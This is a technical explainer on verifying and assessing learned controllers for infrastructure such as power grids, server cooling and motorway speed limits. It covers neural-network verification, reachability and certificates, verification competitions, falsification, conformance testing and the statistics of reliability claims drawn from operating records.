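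The comparison also measures the effect of variable speed limits in general. The rule-based algorithm set the limits for most of the year after the launch, and the learned policy set them for only about the last three and a half months. Because the researchers combined the two periods, the result cannot show whether the learned policy prevented more crashes than the rules did. They describe the figures as preliminary, and the numbers are small enough that chance could account for part of the difference.

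The safeguards work without a validated model of the traffic because they concern only what the signs show.

### A shielded grid controller in simulation

Power lines are harder to protect in this way because the limit applies to the resulting current, not to the command. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a learned policy can either do nothing or disconnect one line, which can redirect power away from an overloaded part of the grid. Before each action, a program called a shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if any line's predicted loading, measured as a fraction of its thermal limit, exceeds a threshold.

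The paper's description is inconsistent. The threshold is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. In the main text, the shield looks for the nearest acceptable action, but in the appendix it replaces a rejected action with doing nothing. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing two figures, so its results need independent confirmation.

For the stress tests, Malik forced a line out of service on a small simulated grid and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. The "two-level" controller in the table uses a learned policy to choose broad goals for the grid's layout and a separate layer to carry them out.

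| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the single policy, but lines still reached an average peak of 14 per cent above their limit, probably because the outage sometimes left no safe action. When a line trips, its power moves to other lines, so even doing nothing can be dangerous. The shield also looks only one step ahead, so it misses overloads that build up later, as Malik acknowledges.

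The two-level controller did much better, but the shield rejected only one of its actions every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy and its choice of goals. The stress tests did not include the two-level controller without the shield, so they cannot confirm this.

Malik also ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. All survived the full 200 steps. Safety checks lowered the two-level controller's average peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. The single policy survived without a shield, with an average peak loading of 0.88, so the test does not support the claim that a single policy is too fragile for such a grid.

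The grid, the outages and the measurements are simulated, and the policy receives the complete state of the grid. The shield also predicts with the simulator's own model, so the tests cannot show how it would perform with an inaccurate one. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator, or conservative approximations. A useful next test would be to give the shield wrong line ratings and an outdated network layout, and count the overloads it lets through.

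## Verifying the controller before it is connected

Engineers can learn a good deal about a controller and its safeguards before connecting either to the plant. A sensible plan combines proofs, which cover every case within stated limits but apply to a mathematical model, with tests, which can use real equipment but cover only the cases that are run. It starts with cheap checks on small parts and ends with expensive ones on the real hardware.

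### The order of work

1. State the property the controller must have, in a form that is either true or false.
2. Verify the learned component on its own, for every input it could receive.
3. Verify the closed loop, with the component connected to a model of the plant.
4. Search for failures in a simulation that is more detailed than the proof could handle.
5. Test the finished controller on its real hardware.

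One failing run disproves a property, so it is worth simulating a few runs before attempting a proof. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a program called CORA that simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the property.

A property must specify the starting conditions, the permitted disturbances, the time span and the limit before it can be proved, so "the server hall stays cool" is too vague. A provable version is that if the hall starts within 1 °C of its target temperature, and unmodelled effects change the hall's temperature by at most 0.1 °C a minute, it always stays within 1 °C of the target.

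The limit also has to apply at the right times. Su and colleagues distinguish instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative ones, which restrict a sum or an average. A power line that runs at 90 per cent of its rating for 50 minutes and 130 per cent for ten averages 97 per cent over the hour, so it meets a limit on the hourly average but may still overheat.

The timing assumed for the controller can change the verification result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' test problems, a neural network steadies a pendulum. Three verification programs modeled the network as updating its command 20 times a second and holding it in between, and they proved the property being checked. A fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation with the same network and pendulum.

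### Bounding the output of a neural network

Suppose a small network sets the cooling in the hall. Its input x is the temperature's deviation from target in °C, and its output u is the amount of cooling, where one unit balances the heat from the servers. The network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
u = h₁ − h₂

The valve accepts commands from −0.5 to 2.5. An engineer wants to prove that the command u stays in that range for every x between −1 and 1. Trying a thousand values of x would not prove this, because the values between them would be untested.

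The simplest method passes a range through the network instead of a number. As x goes from −1 to 1, 2x + 1 goes from −1 to 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. The upper bound combines h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is 0.5 or less.

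Better methods keep track of x by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above 1.5x + 1.5, and h₂ is never below 0.75(2x − 1) = 1.5x − 0.75. Subtracting gives

u ≤ (1.5x + 1.5) − (1.5x − 0.75) = 2.25

A similar pair of lines gives u ≥ −0.25, which proves the property. The lower line would still be valid with any factor from 0 to 1 in place of 0.75, and verification programs search for the factor that gives the tightest bound.

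If the valve accepted only 0 to 2.1, even these bounds would be too wide. The program would then split the problem at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Within each piece, each neuron is either always on or always off, so the graph of u is a straight line and the bounds are exact. The true range of u is 0 to 2. Given enough time, splitting always works for networks of this type, but 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical programs therefore split only where the bounds are too loose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best programs now use much the same combination of linear bounds and splitting, run on graphics processors.

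### Proving something about the loop

The valve will accept every command, but that does not mean the hall stays cool. For that, the engineer needs a model of the hall. Let it be

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5 − 0.5u(k) + w(k)

with one step a minute. The servers warm the hall by 0.5 °C a minute, each unit of cooling removes as much, and w is the model error, at most 0.1 °C in either direction.

**Reachability analysis** computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the model could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for that many steps. Keeping the sets small is difficult. If the engineer bounds x and u separately, with x between −1 and 1 and u between 0 and 2, the range for the next deviation is ±1.6 °C. This range allows for a hot hall with the cooling off, a combination this network never produces. Accounting for how u depends on x shrinks the range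 to ±0.6 °C after one minute, ±0.2 °C after two and ±0.1 °C after three.

A reachability proof usually covers one set of starting states and a limited time. In one of the competition problems, all four programs proved that a car keeps a safe distance during the first five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, but their proofs do not cover what happens after that.

**A Lyapunov certificate** gives a guarantee with no time limit. The engineer looks for a quantity that falls at every step until the plant is close to its target. Here that quantity can be the size of the deviation from the target temperature. If the deviation is 0.5 °C or less, the network cancels it and leaves only w, which is at most 0.1 °C. If it is between 0.5 and 1 °C, it falls by at least 0.4 °C. The modelled hall therefore settles within 0.1 °C of its target and stays there.

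**A barrier certificate** proves the weaker claim that the plant never leaves its safe region, in this case ±1 °C. The proof only has to show that one step from anywhere inside the region ends inside it. It tolerates more model error, since it still holds if w can reach 0.5. But it does not show that the controller controls the temperature well, because one that let the temperature vary across the whole region all day would also pass.

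### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is a competition for programs that verify neural networks in isolation. In 2025 it had seven programs and 25 sets of problems, with networks from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for the largest network change only one pixel of an image. Problems closer to control use much smaller networks. One set uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each. Three programs solved all 186 problems in that set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

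Another set of problems involves checking safety certificates for control tasks. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the plants have two to six state variables. These problems are harder than checking small changes around one input because the certificate has to hold throughout the state space. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 12 problems. CORA solved 11 and got the other wrong.

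Wrong verdicts matter more to an assessor than unsolved problems. On a set of 200 image problems, the program NNV reported 190 properties as proven, while α,β-CROWN found violations in 29, so their verdicts conflict on at least 19. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an assessor should ask which method produced a result. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. When they accepted violations with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of incorrect or unsupported results rose from 5 to 17 for the runner-up, NeuralSAT, and from 0 to 19 for NNV, but stayed at 0 for α,β-CROWN. If a verdict depends on the sixth decimal place, the engineer should tighten the limit and prove the property with some margin.

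ARCH-COMP tests closed loops, and its problems are far smaller. In 2026 no controller had more than about a thousand neurons and no plant more than 12 state variables. These are some of the results from Sasaki and colleagues:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 (position, speed and acceleration of each car) | 5 s | Proved by all four programs, in 0.1 to 3 s |
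| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | Proved by CORA in 33 s and by CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only by CORA, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved, although simulated runs look safe |

For the pole on the cart, CORA had to shrink the range of each of the four starting values to 40 per cent, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original combinations. The controller acts 50 times a second, and the bounds get slightly looser each time. A controller that acts every 30 seconds, like the one on Google's server floor, makes 2,880 decisions a day, almost six times as many as the pole controller makes in its ten seconds. Certificates with no time limit are therefore attractive for infrastructure, if they can be found.

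The 12 problems were the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and the four programs solved essentially the same ones as the year before. JuliaReach became faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14. The way a network is trained affects verification time more. For two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to allow for uncertain measurements. Engineers who plan to verify a network should therefore train it in a way that makes verification easier.

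No problem in this competition is close to the size of a city's traffic network. The Ingolstadt network alone has 158 lanes at its stop lines. For systems of that size, engineers can verify one component, or a small safeguard around it, but not the whole control loop.

### Two cases from power systems

One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns optimal power flow, the calculation of generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. A neural network predicts the solution from the loads. The verification program has to bound how far that prediction could violate the power balance, the line ratings, or the limits on generators and voltages. The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs.

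The power flow equations contain sines and cosines, which the competition's format for properties cannot express, so the designers built the check into the network as extra layers. The proof covers only small changes around a load pattern with a known good solution, and Kaulen and colleagues note that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. A successful proof would be useful for steady flows near that pattern, but it would not cover how inverters respond to a fault.

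*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) instead checks each decision as it arises. Grid operators want the system to survive the loss of any single line, a rule they call N-1. Calculating every possible outage exactly takes too long to repeat after each action, so they use a fast approximation to decide which outages to skip. Manoharan's approximation is a linear formula, though a learned model could take its place. For each operating point, the method works as follows.

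1. The formula gives every possible outage a danger score.
2. The program draws a random sample of outages, whatever their scores, and calculates them exactly.
3. It raises a threshold on the score for as long as the sample supports, with 90 per cent confidence, the claim that at most 15 per cent of the outages below it would overload a line.
4. It calculates every outage above the threshold exactly and trusts the rest.

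Fifteen sampled outages below the threshold are enough if none of them causes an overload, because 0.85¹⁵ is less than 0.1. The experiments needed 27 because the program also chose among eight sample sizes. The sample comes from the present operating point, so the guarantee still holds after a change in conditions that would invalidate a conformal bound based on old records. A poor formula only increases the number of exact calculations needed.

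| Test | Method | Trusted outages that overload a line | Outages calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354-node grid under stress | Linear formula alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| | Threshold fitted to past data | 67.1% | Almost none |
| | Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |
| 300-node grid, new controller | Threshold fitted to past data | 16.6% | 54% |
| | Audited method | 4.3% | 84% |

One of the paper's tables gives 23 per cent for the larger grid, but two others give 47, which also fits the savings in the abstract. The new controller in the second test minimised cost and did not account for the N-1 rule. It raised the share of dangerous outages from 30 to 61 per cent. Manoharan did not test a learned controller.

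The results show clearly that a threshold fitted to past data can fail when a new controller moves the grid elsewhere. It is less clear whether the audited method is safe enough. At each operating point on the larger grid, it accepts predictions for about 930 outages without calculating them, and misses overloads in about ten of these (1.1 per cent). The guarantee, with its limit of 15 per cent, would permit well over a hundred. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent means calculating 76 per cent of the outages on that grid and every outage on the two smaller grids in the study. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a way to set priorities, not as a replacement for a full check where the rules require one.

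### Searching for failures in simulation

When engineers cannot prove that a controller is safe, they can search for conditions that make it fail. In falsification, a program measures how close each simulated run comes to its limit, then changes the starting state and disturbances to bring the next run closer. If a hall has a limit of 27 °C and a run peaks at 26.2 °C, the margin is 0.8 °C, and the program looks for a run with a margin below zero.

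Finding a violation can be very quick. In an ARCH-COMP problem with a double pendulum, JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation by the controller labelled "more robust" in 0.4 seconds. Proving a looser property for a second controller took it 14 minutes.

Failing to find a violation is only weak evidence that a controller is safe. SobolBox, one of the VNN-COMP programs, searches for violations by sampling and declares a property safe if it finds none. It declared 795 of 1,080 sentence-classification problems safe, while α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of them safe and reported violations in all the others.

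Rare-event simulation is used to estimate how often rare failures occur. If one run in a million fails, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a pump fault occurs in one run in 1,000. The engineer simulates it in half of the runs and counts each failure in those runs as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 50 of 10,000 runs fail, all with the pump fault, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. Plain simulation would probably have shown no failures in 10,000 runs.

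Another option is splitting, in which the program saves the runs that get part of the way to a failure and restarts several copies of each from that point. If a failure requires passing six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, about 32,000 partial runs can ideally give the same accuracy as 100 million ordinary runs.

Both methods make the answer more precise, but they do not make the simulator more accurate. Suppose a failure requires a normally distributed disturbance to exceed 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million simulated runs. If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the simulated one, failures are about eight times as frequent. A 10 per cent error would be hard to notice in ordinary operation. A simulator can also lack the mechanism that causes a failure, and then no search of the simulator will find that failure.

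### When the plant lies outside the proof

Proofs have the same weakness. A proof about a model applies to the plant only if the model's error set, the range allowed for w, contains the difference between the plant's behavior and the model's at every state and action the proof covers.

Suppose the cooling in the example takes effect one minute late. If the hall is 1 °C too warm and the cooling has been off, the network orders two units and the model predicts a deviation of 0.5 °C a minute later, but the real deviation is 1.5 °C. The model error of 1 °C is ten times the bound in the Lyapunov proof and twice what the barrier proof can tolerate, so neither proof applies to this hall, although both remain correct for the hall they assume. Near the target, the late cooling also makes the temperature swing in a six-minute cycle that never dies out.

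Even a flawless proof of stability on the standard model of the western grid would not have kept the grid from breaking up in August 1996. The gap between the model and the real system is easy to overlook when the model is learned. One VNN-COMP problem asks for a Lyapunov proof for a small quadrotor, but its designers replaced the equations of flight with a neural network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore applies to the network, and someone still has to bound the difference between the network and the aircraft.

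### Conformance testing

Conformance testing looks for such differences in recorded data. For each step of a recorded run, the engineer works out what w would have to be for the model to produce the measured result. Suppose the hall is 0.4 °C too warm and receives 1.8 units of cooling. The model predicts a deviation of 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0. If the measured deviation is 0.07 °C, it is within the permitted error of 0.1, so the step conforms. If it is 0.16 °C, the step does not conform, and the engineer can either widen the error set and repeat the proof or find out what the model leaves out. If some states have no sensor, the engineer can check whether the whole measured run lies inside the model's reachable sets.

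The choice of runs matters more than their number. In the hall with late cooling, the error is half the change in cooling from one minute to the next. While the cooling changes by less than 0.2 units a minute, the error stays below 0.1, so months of quiet operation would not reveal that the model is wrong, but one abrupt change would. Good tests therefore include large steps, the ends of the operating envelope, and safe, scaled-down versions of the manoeuvres that came closest to failure in simulation.

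Conformance testing can show that an error set is too small, but passing tests cannot prove that the set is large enough, however many are run. The testing is still the most useful check available here because it compares the proof's main assumption with the actual plant.

### Testing on real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the engineer connects the finished controller to a computer that simulates the plant in real time. The controller runs on its own processor and communicates through its real cables, so the test can reveal a sensor scaled in the wrong units, a message that arrives late or a restart that resets a valve to zero. For a power converter, the engineer can also connect the real device to an amplifier that imitates the grid.

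The engineer should measure the controller's longest computing time under the heaviest load and check what happens when a decision misses its deadline. The slower version of the Ingolstadt traffic controller could overrun its 10-second interval only because the simulation waited for it, which signals on a real street would not do.

The test should also use the exact network that will go into service. Engineers often round a network's parameters to fit a small processor, and a proof about the original network does not automatically cover the rounded one. These tests still simulate the plant, so any errors in the simulator affect the results. Only shadow mode and a cautious start on the real plant can extend the comparison beyond the simulator.

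### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes applying this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. A control engineer would call these a process model, a property and a verification program.

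Critics object that adequate world models are out of reach. In an essay of the same year on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. He also argued that the systems of most concern are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions completely enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be as narrow as the AI's task and can represent uncertain quantities as ranges, as the example did with w. Wider ranges make the model easier to defend but the property harder to prove.

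A controller can be verified against a range of possible behaviour, but how convincing this is depends on the property being proved. The approach is convincing for a server hall, where the capacity of the power supply limits how fast the temperature can rise. It is much weaker for a motorway, because a range wide enough to cover everything drivers might do would leave hardly any useful property to prove. Power grids fall in between, because engineers know some of the equipment much better than the rest.

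Grids may also provide a practical trial of the idea. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and named energy networks among the possible applications. Besides a proof on a grid model, a convincing demonstration would require the researchers to publish the error set the proof assumes and compare it with recordings of real disturbances, including some not used to build the model.

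## Judging how much measured performance proves

A supplier may argue that proofs and process models are unnecessary if a controller has already run for months without causing harm. The argument appeals to owners of learned controllers because it treats the controller as a closed box, so nobody has to validate a model of the plant. Written out in full, it has these premises:

1. The record is long enough for the dangerous failure rate that the owner wants to claim.
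2. The recorded conditions are representative of future use, and the trials are independent of one another.
3. Someone would have noticed any dangerous failure, and there were none.
4. The controller and its environment will stay the same.

If all of these are true, the conclusion is sound, and the assessor doesn't need to know how the controller works. Suppliers tend to document the length of the record much better than the rest.

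### How many hours a claim needs

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

If λT is 3, this probability is about 0.05. A controller with a rate above 3/T would therefore produce a clean record of T hours less than 5 per cent of the time. An assessor who sees such a record can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that

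λ < 3/T

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the hours each safety integrity level (SIL) would need on this basis. The figures below are for 95 per cent confidence, converted into years.

| Claimed limit, dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | At one site | At 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
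| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

The last column is calculated as if the sites were independent, which can hide how few conditions the data cover. In the first row, 30 hours at 1,000 sites satisfies the formula but covers little more than one day's weather.

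The test is also difficult for good controllers to pass. A controller whose true failure rate equals the claimed limit has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, its true rate must be about 1/28 of the limit. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/T, but the assessor can still support the claim by asking for 58 per cent more hours without another failure. If an engineer repairs the fault, however, the existing record comes from a different controller.

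For a function that acts only on demand, such as a protective relay, the assessor counts demands instead of hours. If the probability of failure on each demand is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below one in a thousand, the assessor needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives n = 4,603. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give 4,602, which is the answer if every value of p was equally likely beforehand.

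A relay that has to act once a week would take 88 years to meet that many real demands. Engineers can instead feed it a recorded or simulated fault every ten minutes and finish the test in 32 days. The result applies to the real line only if the mix of test faults matches the mix on that line.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 applied this arithmetic to the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

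Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether engineers could save time by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

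*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

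An observer with no prior knowledge of a system who has seen it run for T hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another T hours without one. In general, the chance of surviving a further t hours is T/(T + t). Six months without a failure therefore give an even chance of six more, but less than a 5 per cent chance of ten more years.

Most infrastructure has less strict reliability targets than an airliner, and its controllers act more slowly. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that slow systems are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than real time. If a controller decides every 30 seconds and a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each decision, simulating the 30 million hours needed for a rate of 10⁻⁷ would take about 11 years on one processor, or six weeks on 100.

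Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in a later review titled *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. Their doubts are then about the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each response was right. For a motorway, the harness includes simulated drivers. Thirty million hours without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but all the earlier difficulties with simulators would still apply.

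The review maintains that engineers can still credibly claim only so much before a system enters service. But it rejects a common reading of the 1993 paper, that software can never support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

### Six months on Interstate 24

The learned speed-limit controller near Nashville has one of the best-documented records of any learned infrastructure controller. Zhang and colleagues analysed its decisions from 8 March to 8 September 2024, which is 184 days or 4,416 hours. If we assume there was no dangerous failure in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such failures depends on what the assessor counts.

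| What counts as a trial | Number | 95% bound per trial | Converted to the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of the whole system | 4,416 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour |
| An hour of one gantry | 295,872 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour |
| One decision | 34,032,683 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour |

The upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures for the whole system is about 7 in 10,000 an hour, so the record cannot rule out one every two months. Dividing the record into smaller units does not change this. Counting the 67 gantries separately gives a bound of about one in 100,000 an hour, close to the upper limit of SIL 1, but only for a single gantry. Counting the 34 million decisions separately gives a number more than a hundred times smaller again, but it is a bound per decision. The system makes 8,040 decisions an hour, so its hourly bound is still about 7 in 10,000.

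The small difference in the last row is worth investigating. If each of the 67 gantries made a decision every 30 seconds, they would make 35.5 million decisions in 184 days. The record is about 4 per cent short of that, equivalent to a week of operation. The gap may be due to routine maintenance, but if the system went down when something had gone wrong, the missing data would be the most informative part of the record.

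The per-gantry figure also depends on the gantries failing independently. But they share one neural network, one software system and one stream of traffic data, and each gantry's decision depends on the limit chosen for the next one downstream. A fault in the neural network could affect all of them at once. For a fault like that, the record covers only 4,416 hours, however many gantries there are.

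### Would anyone have noticed?

All these bounds are valid only if someone recorded every dangerous failure. Ladkin and Littlewood allow the formulas to be used only if every failure is detected, including any that another fault masks. If observers notice only a share q of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(qT), so it is five times weaker when they notice one failure in five, and it can't be calculated when q is unknown.

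Zhang and colleagues' warning results show how low q can be. The controller missed 2.0 per cent of slowdowns according to its own radar but 11.4 per cent according to the cameras, so the radar detected fewer than one in five missed warnings. The radar also overstated the share of false warnings, putting it at 8.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the cameras.

The camera study covered seven gantries for four hours on each of 15 mornings. It included 50,400 decisions, or 0.15 per cent of those in the six-month record.

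The assessor also has to decide what counts as a dangerous failure. If a missed warning counts, the record contains many failures and the formula for a clean record doesn't apply. If only collisions caused by the controller count, someone must identify them. In the first year of variable limits, the corridor had about 42 crashes a month, a rate of about 250 in six months. Few crash reports could establish whether a driver would have braked in time if the sign had shown 40 instead of 50.

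Cooling is much easier to judge because a separate thermometer can record every minute above the temperature limit, and evaluators can count those minutes without first agreeing on the cause.

### When trials are not independent

Successive decisions on Interstate 24 share much of their data, because the traffic measurements are averages over 90 seconds and the controller acts every 30 seconds. If a detector sticks, it may spoil a hundred decisions in a row. When bad decisions cluster like this, a test is more likely to contain none of them than if the same number were spread out independently.

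*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of failure after a failure differs from the average. Suppose a controller fails on one decision in 1,000 overall, but each failure has a 99 per cent chance of being followed immediately by another. Failures then come in runs of about 100, and a new run starts only once in about 100,000 decisions. This controller would get through a test of 4,603 decisions without a failure about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if its failures were independent. An assessor would need about 460,000 decisions without a failure to reach the confidence that 4,603 would give if failures were independent.

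Counting each run as one incident and reporting incidents per hour removes this difficulty. It doesn't help with influences that last for months, such as a mild winter or an installation error common to every site.

The 1,000 sites in the earlier table provide 1,000 times the experience of one site only for failures with local triggers, such as a blocked valve. Other failures have a trigger that reaches every site at once, such as a faulty software update, a clock error or a regional heatwave. For these, 3.4 years of operation at all the sites provide no more experience than 3.4 years at one, which supports a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁴ an hour. These failures would also do the most damage, because the sites would fail together.

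Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams for the same task fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. We should expect identical copies of one neural network to fail together even more often.

### Changes of use and "proven in use"

A record describes the controller under one operational profile, which is how often different conditions occur. If the profile changes, the bound must change too. Suppose that 1 per cent of the hours in the Nashville record involved a crash or a blocked lane, and that the owner wants to use the controller on a road where the figure is 10 per cent. In the worst case, every dangerous failure happens during these incidents. The record contains only 44 incident hours, so the failure rate during incidents could be as high as 3/44, or 6.8 per cent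 an hour. The overall rate on the new road could then be as high as 0.68 per cent an hour, ten times the original bound.

More generally, if the failure rate within each condition stays the same, the bound is multiplied by the largest factor by which any condition has become more common, so it at most doubles if no condition becomes more than twice as common. If a condition is new, there is no bound. The six months near Nashville did not include December, so they provide no evidence about icy roads in the evening dark.

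Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter and require the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the recorded one. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records don't contain this combination because customers have no reason to send it. A new application's inputs differ only in that the combination occasionally occurs by accident, and each time it does, the software stops doing its job.

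Taken literally, their requirement would rule out almost any use of a record, since no two years of traffic are identical. The rule above is more practical, but it works only for conditions the assessor has thought to list, and no one would think to list the maintenance mode. An assessor can reasonably use the rule for a small change at the same site, but should be much more reluctant to use it for a move to another city.

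The term for the general idea in functional safety standards is "proven in use". The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has an annex of "initial guidelines" for judging existing software by its operating experience. In 2015, Ladkin and Littlewood found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They had heard from assessors that many developers simply put their operating hours into the formula and claimed SIL 2, 3 or 4.

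One of their examples is a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the number in the table above. But the formula requires each trial to start afresh, and an operating system carries its internal state from startup to shutdown. One trial is therefore the whole sequence of inputs between startup and shutdown, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. A protection function that returns to the same initial state after every demand fits the formula much better. A controller that stores plans or adapts its parameters carries state forward, as the operating system does.

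Software changes shorten the usable record. By December 2024, the Nashville team had tested 16 releases, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. If one of those refinements went live halfway through the six months, the current version had run for 2,208 hours and its bound was 1.4 × 10⁻³ an hour. The owner can argue that a change was too small to matter, but that argument requires knowledge of the software, which relying on measured performance was supposed to make unnecessary.

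The environment can change without any decision by the owner. Traffic on the corridor was 6.6 per cent heavier in the year after the signs went live than in the year before. Drivers may also learn to ignore a sign that often gives false warnings, or come to rely on one that is usually right, which makes a missed warning more dangerous.

### Starting from what the assessor already knows

Assessors usually start with some evidence about a system, which may include proofs, design reviews and tests of its parts. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the operating record. The assessor expresses their initial belief as probabilities and updates them as results arrive. The usual obstacle is that hardly anyone can assign a probability to every possible failure rate.

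Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, asks the expert for only one statement and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent confident that a protection system fails on fewer than 0.0005 of demands. The worst case that fits this statement is a 99 per cent chance that the probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

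0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

or about one in 95. The result is almost entirely due to the expert's 1 per cent of doubt. To claim one in 1,000 in this way, the expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident in one in 10,000.

After 50 demands without a failure, the maximum probability of failure on the next demand falls sharply, to 0.000573, or one in 1,745. A system that always fails is ruled out because it would have failed on the first demand. The worst remaining possibility is a 1 per cent initial chance that the system fails on about 2 per cent of demands, since such a system could easily get through 50 without failing.

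On their own, 50 demands without a failure would support only the claim, at 99 per cent confidence, that the system fails on no more than about one in 11 demands. Nearly all the strength of the result therefore comes from the expert's initial statement. If the expert had started with 90 per cent confidence instead of 99, the result after the same 50 demands would have been about one in 780.

That initial confidence needs a basis, such as the development method's past record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has met its reliability target in all n earlier projects. If nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify only 92 per cent confidence in another, and few methods have ten comparable projects with well-measured results.

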